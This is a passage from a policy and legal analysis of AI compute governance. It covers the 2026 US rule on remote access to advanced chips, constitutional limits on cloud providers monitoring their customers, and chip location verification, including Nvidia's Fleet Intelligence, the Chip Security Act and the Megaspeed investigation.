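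4. If the sale goes ahead without a licence, the seller tells the data centre that a later change to a restricted use will need one.
5. The data centre then has to watch for such a change, since it is liable for the licence.

The third step has the most effect. Normally an exporter that hears nothing suspicious may go ahead, and a foreign customer can protect its clients' privacy by saying little. Now a customer that says little can lose its order. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to question the firms that rent from it, and those firms have to disclose their owners. Heim and colleagues had proposed one intermediary between the regulator and the developer, whereas this arrangement has two, the exporter and the data centre, and the exporter never deals with the developer.

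This arrangement lets BIS draw on many more people than it employs to check customers, but the evidence is weaker because the seller receives a description of checks that somebody else carried out. If a Chinese firm uses a shell company to deceive the data centre, the seller will probably receive the same false information. The data centre also has a reason not to check too closely, because it wants both the customer's rent and the next shipment. The rule is likely to work better against open rentals, like Tencent's, than against disguised ones.

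Sellers have so far responded by refusing more business than the rule requires. In early November, before BIS acted, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays a CNBC report that sellers now turn away neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese clients. The rule's threshold is far higher, at 758 H100s, but a seller would find it much easier to prove that it had made no sale than that a data centre had stayed below the threshold.

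Lenders have become cautious too. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. Leon adds that Asian operators are now offering their servers to American customers, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips has fallen about 7 per cent in a month. Operators therefore lose some income when they cut off Chinese tenants, but other customers can take up part of the capacity.

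The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. If the recipient is a US company or belongs to one, the seller can instead include the shipment in a monthly report to BIS. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

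These reports could help BIS notice that a small company had bought a suspiciously large number of servers, but they record deliveries, not what happens to the chips afterwards. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to routinely report certain training runs. Under the new rule, BIS learns about customers mainly from licence applications, filings for recommender systems, or records it requests from sellers.

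Shipments to the region have slowed sharply anyway. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

### Whether BIS had the authority

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500, and cloud companies relied on the guidance for years. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power to regulate such access. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the law allows everything in the new rule.

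BIS can answer that it regulates the chips, not the rental service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict goods according to how people will use them, and a sale to a data centre is plainly an export. Six months before the rule, Tan thought BIS could already restrict foreign clouds by attaching conditions to chip exports. The regulations also define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, which helps BIS in the case of the Thai operator. But the argument is weaker there, because the operator still owns and runs the chips, and BIS had said for 17 years that a remote user receives no controlled item.

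Another dispute is over whether a 2023 rule already covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely. In October 2023, BIS required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that the requirement covered the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS now maintains that it also covered sales to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power remotely, and has invited companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats BIS's position as a retroactive ban, and in May Tan had described such rentals as perfectly legal.

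The outcome matters to operators of data centres with one dominant Chinese tenant, since they may have to decide whether to report themselves for something they were told was lawful. A court might not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export decisions from most of the usual judicial review, so the question may first come up as a defence in an enforcement case.

### The case against cloud controls

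One objection to cloud controls is that the United States can watch Chinese developers more easily if they rent from American companies. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers move to their own data centres with domestic chips, the agencies lose that source.

How much they would lose depends on whose cloud the developers were using. The Act reaches American providers operating abroad, but it may not reach a foreign neocloud. Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of it. DayOne and Bridge Data Centres operate those sites. Neither is a US cloud company, though an American provider could still be running chips inside their buildings. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence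 is worth the advantage China gets from the compute. The intelligence would be a better argument for letting Chinese firms rent from American hyperscalers than for letting them rent from anybody.

Another objection is that buyers will turn to Chinese chips. Customer checks cost money and drive away tenants, so a data centre in Southeast Asia might prefer hardware without American conditions. Tan answers that Chinese suppliers have too few AI chips to export many in the near term. They may also struggle to meet demand at home. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the developer DeepSeek is training its next main model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, but that Huawei's planned chips will still trail Nvidia's best. The risk that buyers will switch therefore grows with time, and the new rule may speed this up by giving Chinese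 firms a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

For now the rule seems to be limiting Chinese firms' access to compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops sets back China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping 60 per cent would mean a delay of more than six months. The model estimates the delay in compute. The delay in the quality of AI systems would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them.

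BIS may be too small to achieve anything like 60 per cent. Tan reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by controlling physical shipments. Defenders of the rule can reply that sellers and data centres will do most of the checking, and BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year. But those will be hard cases that only the government can decide, and ChinaTalk reports that licences have been taking longer to process in recent years. BIS also has to judge claims about recommender systems and find intermediaries that lied, as prosecutors suspect some did in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

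Tan suggested a narrower scheme that would suit a small agency better. BIS would apply strict checks to companies already on its blacklist, the Entity List, and audit other customers only above a compute threshold. It would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train leading models. BIS chose a much broader scheme, with a limit of 758 H100s.

WilmerHale quotes BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that BIS, the agency responsible for enforcing it, was not its strongest supporter. Trump said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, may have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

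China can retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures. The countries that host the data centres also have a grievance, because they lose revenue to a foreign law that applies on their soil. BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict their imports or their access to chips.

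Supporters think the controls improve Washington's position in such disputes, because a licence to buy American chips is worth little in a negotiation if the other side can rent better ones in Malaysia. Tan considers this plausible but warns that the United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once, and that acting early gives up leverage for a modest gain. The warning is less relevant now that BIS has acted, though BIS can still bargain over individual licences.

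### American data centres, the Act and Europe

Chips in Virginia have never left the United States, so section 744.24 does not apply to them. A Chinese company can rent there without a licence, and Nanos and colleagues note that it can also build its own data centre in the country and use it from abroad. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese firms are already seeking access to American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China, although large enough clusters are hard to find.

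This result conflicts with the rule's aim of keeping Chinese developers away from American chips, but it is less of a problem for visibility, since US agencies have more legal power over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Johor. Tan argued that Congress should address foreign and domestic rentals together, because a ban on foreign rentals alone would push customers towards domestic ones. The Remote Access Security Act would allow this. BIS could then require providers in the United States and abroad to verify their buyers and end users, with civil and criminal penalties for those who didn't. BIS would still have to write the regulations, and Congress has yet to pass the Act. If the Senate doesn't vote on it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

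The European Union's main laws on AI and network security do not require cloud providers to check customers or report their use. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but the cloud provider has no duty to confirm the figure or report the run. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers and data-centre operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents, the role that Heim and colleagues call the securer. A French data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer needs a US licence, but neither European law requires it to tell EU authorities who the customer is.

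## Search law and customer confidentiality

A cloud provider that reports on its customers to a US agency may be helping the government conduct a search that the Fourth Amendment restricts. The amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. A judge must find probable cause before issuing one, and the warrant must describe what the police may search. If the police search unlawfully, a defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence, though the court may still admit it if the officers relied on a warrant in good faith.

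In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) applied these principles to cloud providers. Lu concluded that the government could probably require reports of how much compute a customer used, but that it would face serious constitutional challenges if it made providers open customers' encrypted code and data.

### When a private firm acts for the state

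The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. If a landlord opens a tenant's desk out of curiosity and gives the police the letters inside, the landlord may have wronged the tenant but hasn't breached the amendment. Under the private-search rule, the police can read those letters without a warrant because they learn nothing the landlord hadn't already found. The rule doesn't apply if the landlord was searching on behalf of the police, because a court would then treat the landlord as a government agent.

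The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a private party's search counts as a government search, so the federal appeals courts have devised several. Some courts consider whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or serve its own purposes. Others consider whether the government compelled the search, whether the government and the searcher cooperated, or whether the searcher was performing a public function.

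The closest precedents concern child-abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report any they discover, but not to search for them. Many search anyway, using software that compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it did this, because no statute compelled it to scan. Another court accepted a brief statement from Facebook that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform. Microsoft's explanation that such images could harm its reputation was also enough.

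A duty to report what a provider finds is therefore legally safer than a duty to examine customers' workloads. But a provider can avoid having to report by not looking, and one that looks voluntarily can stop. If Congress required every provider to look, the checks would be more dependable, though courts would be more likely to treat the providers as agents of the state.

Cloud providers would also find it harder than Google did to show a purpose of their own. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train. If they started doing so only after a law required it, they could hardly call it an ordinary business practice. Their best argument would rest on their rules for customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, forbids customers from using its cloud for violence, terrorism or other serious harm, and reserves the right to investigate.

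Even if a court found that a provider was a government agent, the search might still be lawful, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the amendment applied to railway companies' drug tests of their crews, including tests that regulations allowed but did not require. It upheld the warrantless tests, largely because they served rail safety rather than criminal prosecution. A compute mandate might be upheld on similar grounds if the reports went to a safety regulator that couldn't pass them freely to prosecutors. The comparison is imperfect because railway workers were already in a heavily regulated industry, unlike most AI developers.

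### From an alert to a search

If a provider's software flags a customer's workload and the provider tells the police, the private-search rule lets officers see what the provider saw without a warrant, but they need one to go further. Courts disagree about whether officers need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. Two appeals courts have held that officers exceeded the provider's search by opening flagged material that no employee had viewed. Two others allowed it, and in the case involving Google, the judges relied on a finding that the matching software was reliable enough that officers learned nothing new by opening the files.

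That reasoning would be hard to extend to AI workloads. A fingerprint match identifies a particular file, but an alert based on power or network readings indicates at most that a customer is probably training a model. Anyone who then opened the customer's code would learn much more. The provider could have an employee investigate first, but Lu points out that without a convincing business reason to investigate, the provider would again look like a government agent.

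### Bank records, phone records and workloads

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine began with banks, which the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required to keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash dealings. The Supreme Court largely upheld these duties in 1974. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank. In 1979 it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer dials.

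The Supreme Court has weakened the doctrine in cases about phone location data. In 2018 it held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from the network operator. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this to about two hours of location data held by Google, which had logged each phone's position roughly every two minutes. The Court reasoned that such records reveal far more about a person's life than a deposit slip does, and that phone users don't share them in any ordinary sense. It also compared them to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

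Neither reason applies well to chip-hours, which show the size of a project but almost nothing about anyone's private life. Customers also know that the provider counts their chip-hours, because it charges by the hour. Code and training data look much more like stored documents. The table shows how these cases might apply to the main kinds of cloud data, although no court has yet ruled on a compute-monitoring law.

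| Data | Probable position under the Fourth Amendment | What the government would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, owners and payment details | Business records, unprotected | A reporting law or a subpoena |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Business records, unprotected | A reporting law or a subpoena |
| Network addresses and traffic volumes | Usually unprotected, like dialled numbers; detailed logs are less certain | A reporting law for basic records; a warrant would be safer for detailed logs |
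| Code, training data and models | Probably protected, especially if encrypted | A warrant or the customer's consent |

The third row is the hardest to judge. Several courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an internet address, since it conveys nothing of substance. But a continuous record of power use and traffic can reveal what someone is doing. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable but warned that shorter intervals, or easier access for police, might change its conclusion. A cloud customer would have a weaker case, because a data centre isn't a home and the provider measures its own machines. Still, a law giving police a live feed of such readings would be much riskier than one requiring monthly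 totals.

The legal protection of workloads isn't settled either. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message creates no more privacy in law than writing it in a foreign language. Lu disagrees, because encryption is a deliberate way of keeping others out. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important, since the Supreme Court didn't require the user to have encrypted anything. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result on different grounds, treating the location history as Chatrie's personal property, according to the National Law Review. A developer could make a similar claim if its cloud contract says that the developer owns its data.

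Other courts may be less protective of privacy. Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A court might also say that *Chatrie* was about individuals' private lives and has little to do with a company's training runs.

If workloads are protected, taking only a small sample would not remove the need for a warrant. The government told the Court that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, but the Court rejected any such grace period. By the same reasoning, taking ten minutes of a customer's training data would need a warrant as much as taking the whole run. For requests that cover every customer, even a warrant might not be enough. In *Chatrie*, the police searched a database to find a suspect, and the Court left open whether a warrant for that kind of search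 can be valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision may affect other large database searches. A demand for the name of every customer with more than 10,000 chips should be safe because it draws on billing records, but a demand to scan every customer's code for dangerous research would not be.

### What cloud contracts promise

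AWS, Microsoft and Google all promise to limit their own access to customers' data. As Lu describes the terms, AWS accesses or uses customers' content only with their consent and discloses it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser because they let it process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also offer confidential computing.

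A provider would have to change little to report customers' identities and chip-hours, because it already holds these records. If it classifies workloads from power and network readings, it should say so in its terms and explain who might receive the results. To inspect the workloads themselves, it would have to withdraw its main promise of confidentiality. For customers who hold their own keys or use confidential computing, it would also have to redesign the product or stop offering it.

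Clearer terms might help the provider in court, since a person who consents to a search can't usually object to it later. In 2020 a federal judge in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to scans of his files by accepting the company's terms. But in 2010 an appeals court found that an email provider's right to open messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Another judge distinguished between terms that clearly said the company would help the police and terms that only mentioned the police in passing. Lu found that none of the three large cloud providers says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. If Congress made every provider add such a clause, a developer couldn't avoid it by renting elsewhere, and a court might doubt that the developer's consent was voluntary.

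Statutes also protect customer confidentiality. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that statute already requires a warrant for stored content. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars firms that sell computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies and customer consent. A provider that monitors for its own reasons can use what it learns to close an account, but it may not be allowed to tell an agency. Congress could remove this obstacle by requiring providers to report, but a voluntary agreement between the agency and the provider would also need the customers' consent.

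### Reports, opinions and backdoors

The provider could challenge a reporting mandate on its own behalf under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally allow laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. A report of chip-hours should easily meet that standard. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have required reports on whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, but it didn't explain how to determine this. Lu argues that such an assessment is partly opinion, so courts might examine it more strictly.

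Forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would be even harder to defend. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the courts never settled the question. Lu contends that encryption software expresses a company's views on privacy, so an order to undermine it would be compelled speech. This seems weaker than the Fourth Amendment argument, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and the main precedents concerned academics' encryption code. Lu's practical objection is stronger. A backdoor would expose every customer to find a few, and those few could evade detection by adding their own encryption or splitting up their work.

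### Customers outside the United States

The US Constitution protects foreign customers less than American ones. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia would probably have no Fourth Amendment claim and would have to rely on its contract and local law.

Local law can conflict with American demands for data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and does not treat a foreign order as enforceable unless an international agreement supports it. An American provider with servers in Frankfurt could therefore break European law by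 obeying a US warrant. Because the GDPR covers information about people, it would mostly not apply to records of a company's chip-hours, but it would apply to the names of the company's owners.

The November 2026 export rule creates a similar problem for non-American data centres. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers have to ask about these data centres' customers. A French operator that has promised its tenants secrecy could therefore lose its next shipment if it keeps that promise. It can't cite the American rule as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because only EU or member-state law counts, so it would need another ground for sharing the owners' names. It might avoid most of the conflict by telling the supplier only whether the rule covers any of its customers and how much computing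 power they use. New contracts could also permit that disclosure.

Heim and colleagues warn that monitoring duties could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. They propose industry-led privacy standards and argue that other countries need to adopt similar rules so that developers don't move to places with less oversight.

### The surveillance objection

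A system built to find dangerous training runs would also give the government records of which companies are about to train large models, who owns those companies, and where they rent compute. An administration in a dispute with a developer could use these records to track the developer's plans or pressure its compute providers. Recording more about each workload would make the system more useful for purposes unrelated to safety.

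It could also favour incumbents. Large cloud companies can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers than a small neocloud can, and several of them compete with the developers they would inspect. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their scheme covers only providers and customers with very large AI workloads. That would not hold for a threshold as low as the export rule's 758 H100s. A large cloud company already knows how many chips a rival rents from it, but a duty to examine code would give it a legal reason to study the rival's methods.

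Lu's main proposed safeguard is to collect only identity, payment and usage records, and only from a limited set of companies. These records are easy to measure but are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A threshold would spare small customers if the government raised it as chips became faster. The law could require an agency to get a warrant naming the customer for anything beyond the basic records. It could also forbid using the records for unrelated investigations and set a date for deleting them. Limiting how the records can be used would reassure customers and help the government argue, as in the railway case, that the monitoring served safety and not prosecution.

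With these limits, a duty to identify large customers and report their chip-hours would probably survive a challenge in the United States, as would a duty to report violations the provider already knows about. Congress could combine the two so that a provider couldn't avoid its duty to report by keeping no records. A requirement to classify every workload from power and network readings is less likely to survive. Its chances would be better if an alert led first to a question for the customer and only later, with other evidence, to a warrant request.

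Routinely inspecting American customers' code without a warrant would probably fail in court, and so would requiring a general backdoor. But some rules depend on what is inside a workload, such as the export rule's exclusion for recommender systems. In those cases the government could grant the exclusion only to customers who let an independent auditor inspect their workloads. Customers who refused would have to apply for a licence.

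## Chip makers as monitors of their own customers

Congress is close to requiring chip makers to track the location of the chips they export. This is much less intrusive than inspecting a customer's code, and most of the customers would be foreign companies with no Fourth Amendment claim. Nvidia is in some ways better placed to do this than a cloud provider, which sees only its own machines. Nvidia could in principle notice that chips it sold to one company had turned up at another. But it also makes its money by selling those chips, and throughout 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that any were being diverted to China.

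### From delay to distance

Researchers have concentrated on a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main parts, which work together as follows:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and returns the result, an attestation of its identity.
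3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip answered, and the random number shows that nobody recorded the answer earlier.
4. The server stops the clock and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further from the server than

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

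Mainland China is about 2,200 km from Johor in Malaysia, and the Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km away. A chip that answers a Johor server within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in China. It could be in Singapore or in Jakarta, about 900 km away, so the test wouldn't show whether the chip had left Malaysia.

A slow answer is less informative, because every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Some delay is normal, since data seldom travels in a straight line and the network equipment and the chip's signing take time. If a chip in Johor took 25 milliseconds to answer, the test would show only that it was within 2,500 km of the server, which no longer rules out southern China. The operator can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, because congestion can only make a chip look further away. If the answers are still slow,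 the operator needs a server closer to the chip.

None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS also estimates that the world's main data centres would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so the monitor might not have to install all of its own. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects a location-checking law to add ten employees to BIS, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

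### False answers and silent chips

Relaying the server's messages through a computer in Johor would not hide a chip in Shenzhen, because the messages would still take time to travel to Shenzhen and back. A smuggler would do better to copy the secret key out of the chip and have a computer in Johor answer in its place, so the method depends on how hard the key is to extract. It also depends on the landmark servers. Anyone who controlled one could report false times, so a careful monitor would use several under separate control.

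Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, 50% faster than signals in fibre. A smuggler with a chain of radio links could in theory answer within 10 milliseconds from 1,500 km away. China is farther than that from Johor, but a monitor should still use the higher speed in its calculations.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than measuring signal delay, but GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS paper, judged that delay was precise enough for export control and harder to falsify.

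A chip that is switched off can't respond. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when many of them disappear. According to Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher quoted by Transformer, smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and send them on to China. Those chips may not be connected to a network until they reach China. Some honest customers also keep their computers off the internet for security. A monitor needs another method for these customers and for chips still in boxes.

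| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | A particular chip is within a certain distance of a server | Fails for chips that are unplugged or offline |
| Site inspection | The chips are there on the day | Takes a lot of labour; the customer may refuse access, or move the chips later |
| Video walkthrough | Much the same, for less money | The customer can stage or fake the video |
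| Sworn statement | Who is legally responsible if the claim is false | Provides no independent evidence, and a shell company can vanish |

IAPS suggests combining delay checks for every chip with a video call or visit when something looks wrong. The chip maker would have to treat a chip's failure to make contact for a long time as a reason for a visit. To do that, it needs a list of the chips it has sold and a deadline for each to make contact. The deadline can't be very short, since installation can take months.

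### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That summer, after Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they had no backdoors and no kill switches, which would let the maker disable a chip remotely, and argued that both were bad ideas. A delay check requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* distinguishes such checks from geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a set area. But according to Transformer, Nvidia saw tracking and backdoors as much the same commercial problem, because it could lose the trust of foreign customers over either. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to start by reviewing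 whether they were feasible.

Meanwhile, Nvidia was building a tool that could do some of the tracking. In December 2025 it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that data-centre operators could choose to install. Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software collects each chip's location, power use, temperature and activity, and displays them on a dashboard hosted by Nvidia. It can't switch a chip off. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

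The tool became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations but uses cryptographic attestation only for the last two. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, Nvidia would have to rely on readings from software on the customer's own server. A customer who controls the server could falsify those readings, as with bare-metal rental.

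The industry continued to object. A letter from technology and semiconductor trade associations described location checks as untested and in need of years of further review, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the checks. The group replied that Nvidia itself had called them "technically feasible to develop". Both statements could be true, since the checks could be feasible to develop but still untested on millions of chips against determined smugglers. But by then Nvidia was marketing a product that did part of the job.

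By November 2026 Nvidia had begun to put commercial pressure on operators to use Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips were still there.

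According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents. If the 100,000 chips were all B200s, each with about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, they would make up a little over 1 per cent of that total.

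The requirement leaves several gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so it does not reach the distributors and shell companies through which Grunewald says chips usually leave. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has set no date and has not explained how it will establish location during BIS audits. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. If operators can decide when Nvidia sees the data, the tool may not expose dishonest customers, even though it helps honest ones prove where their chips are.

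Nvidia could in time use the tool to learn much more than location. Its readings on power, temperature and memory resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. A chip maker that received these readings from every neocloud might notice several clusters running in sync, something no single provider could see. It would then hold detailed information about developers who had never signed a contract with it. Some cloud companies that buy its chips also design rival ones. Nvidia hasn't proposed using the tool this way.

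### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a means of location verification before export. The main limit was that the techniques had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, and the department would study whether to require further safeguards later.

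Some critics thought 180 days was far too short, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters answered that no new design was necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contained the key needed for attestation. IAPS estimated that a full system might take as little as six months. Another objection was that foreign buyers might distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei. That risk is hard to measure, though Nvidia has evidently decided to accept it for neoclouds.

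Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026. By then the bill had become less specific about method. CBO describes the House version as covering security mechanisms that might include site audits, sworn statements or location trackers. In the Senate, the Act became part of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had been discussing the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

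On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to put all three into the final defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Chip Security Act at that stage required exported AI chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. It was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

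Inventory monitoring can cover chips still in boxes, which location tracking by delay check can't, but it depends on an accurate count. If the Commerce Department accepts an operator's own records, the Act may add little to what sellers already collect. If the department requires someone else to count the chips, the seller will need a right of access to its customers' buildings, probably written into the sales contract. In the case that did most to revive the bill, Nvidia had tried to count chips and its customer had obstructed the count.

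### Megaspeed and the boxes

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, began as a spin-off from a Chinese games business. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. The company denies any wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. As of the end of November 2026, prosecutors had not charged the company or its executives.

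Location checks and site visits can help test the allegation that chips were smuggled to China, but not the allegation that they were rented to Alibaba. If Alibaba used chips in Malaysia over a network, every chip would have passed a location check. Nvidia could have detected the rental only by asking Megaspeed who its customers were, which the November remote-access rule now requires sellers to do.

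Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued in November 2026. According to the statement, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The two departments did not explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

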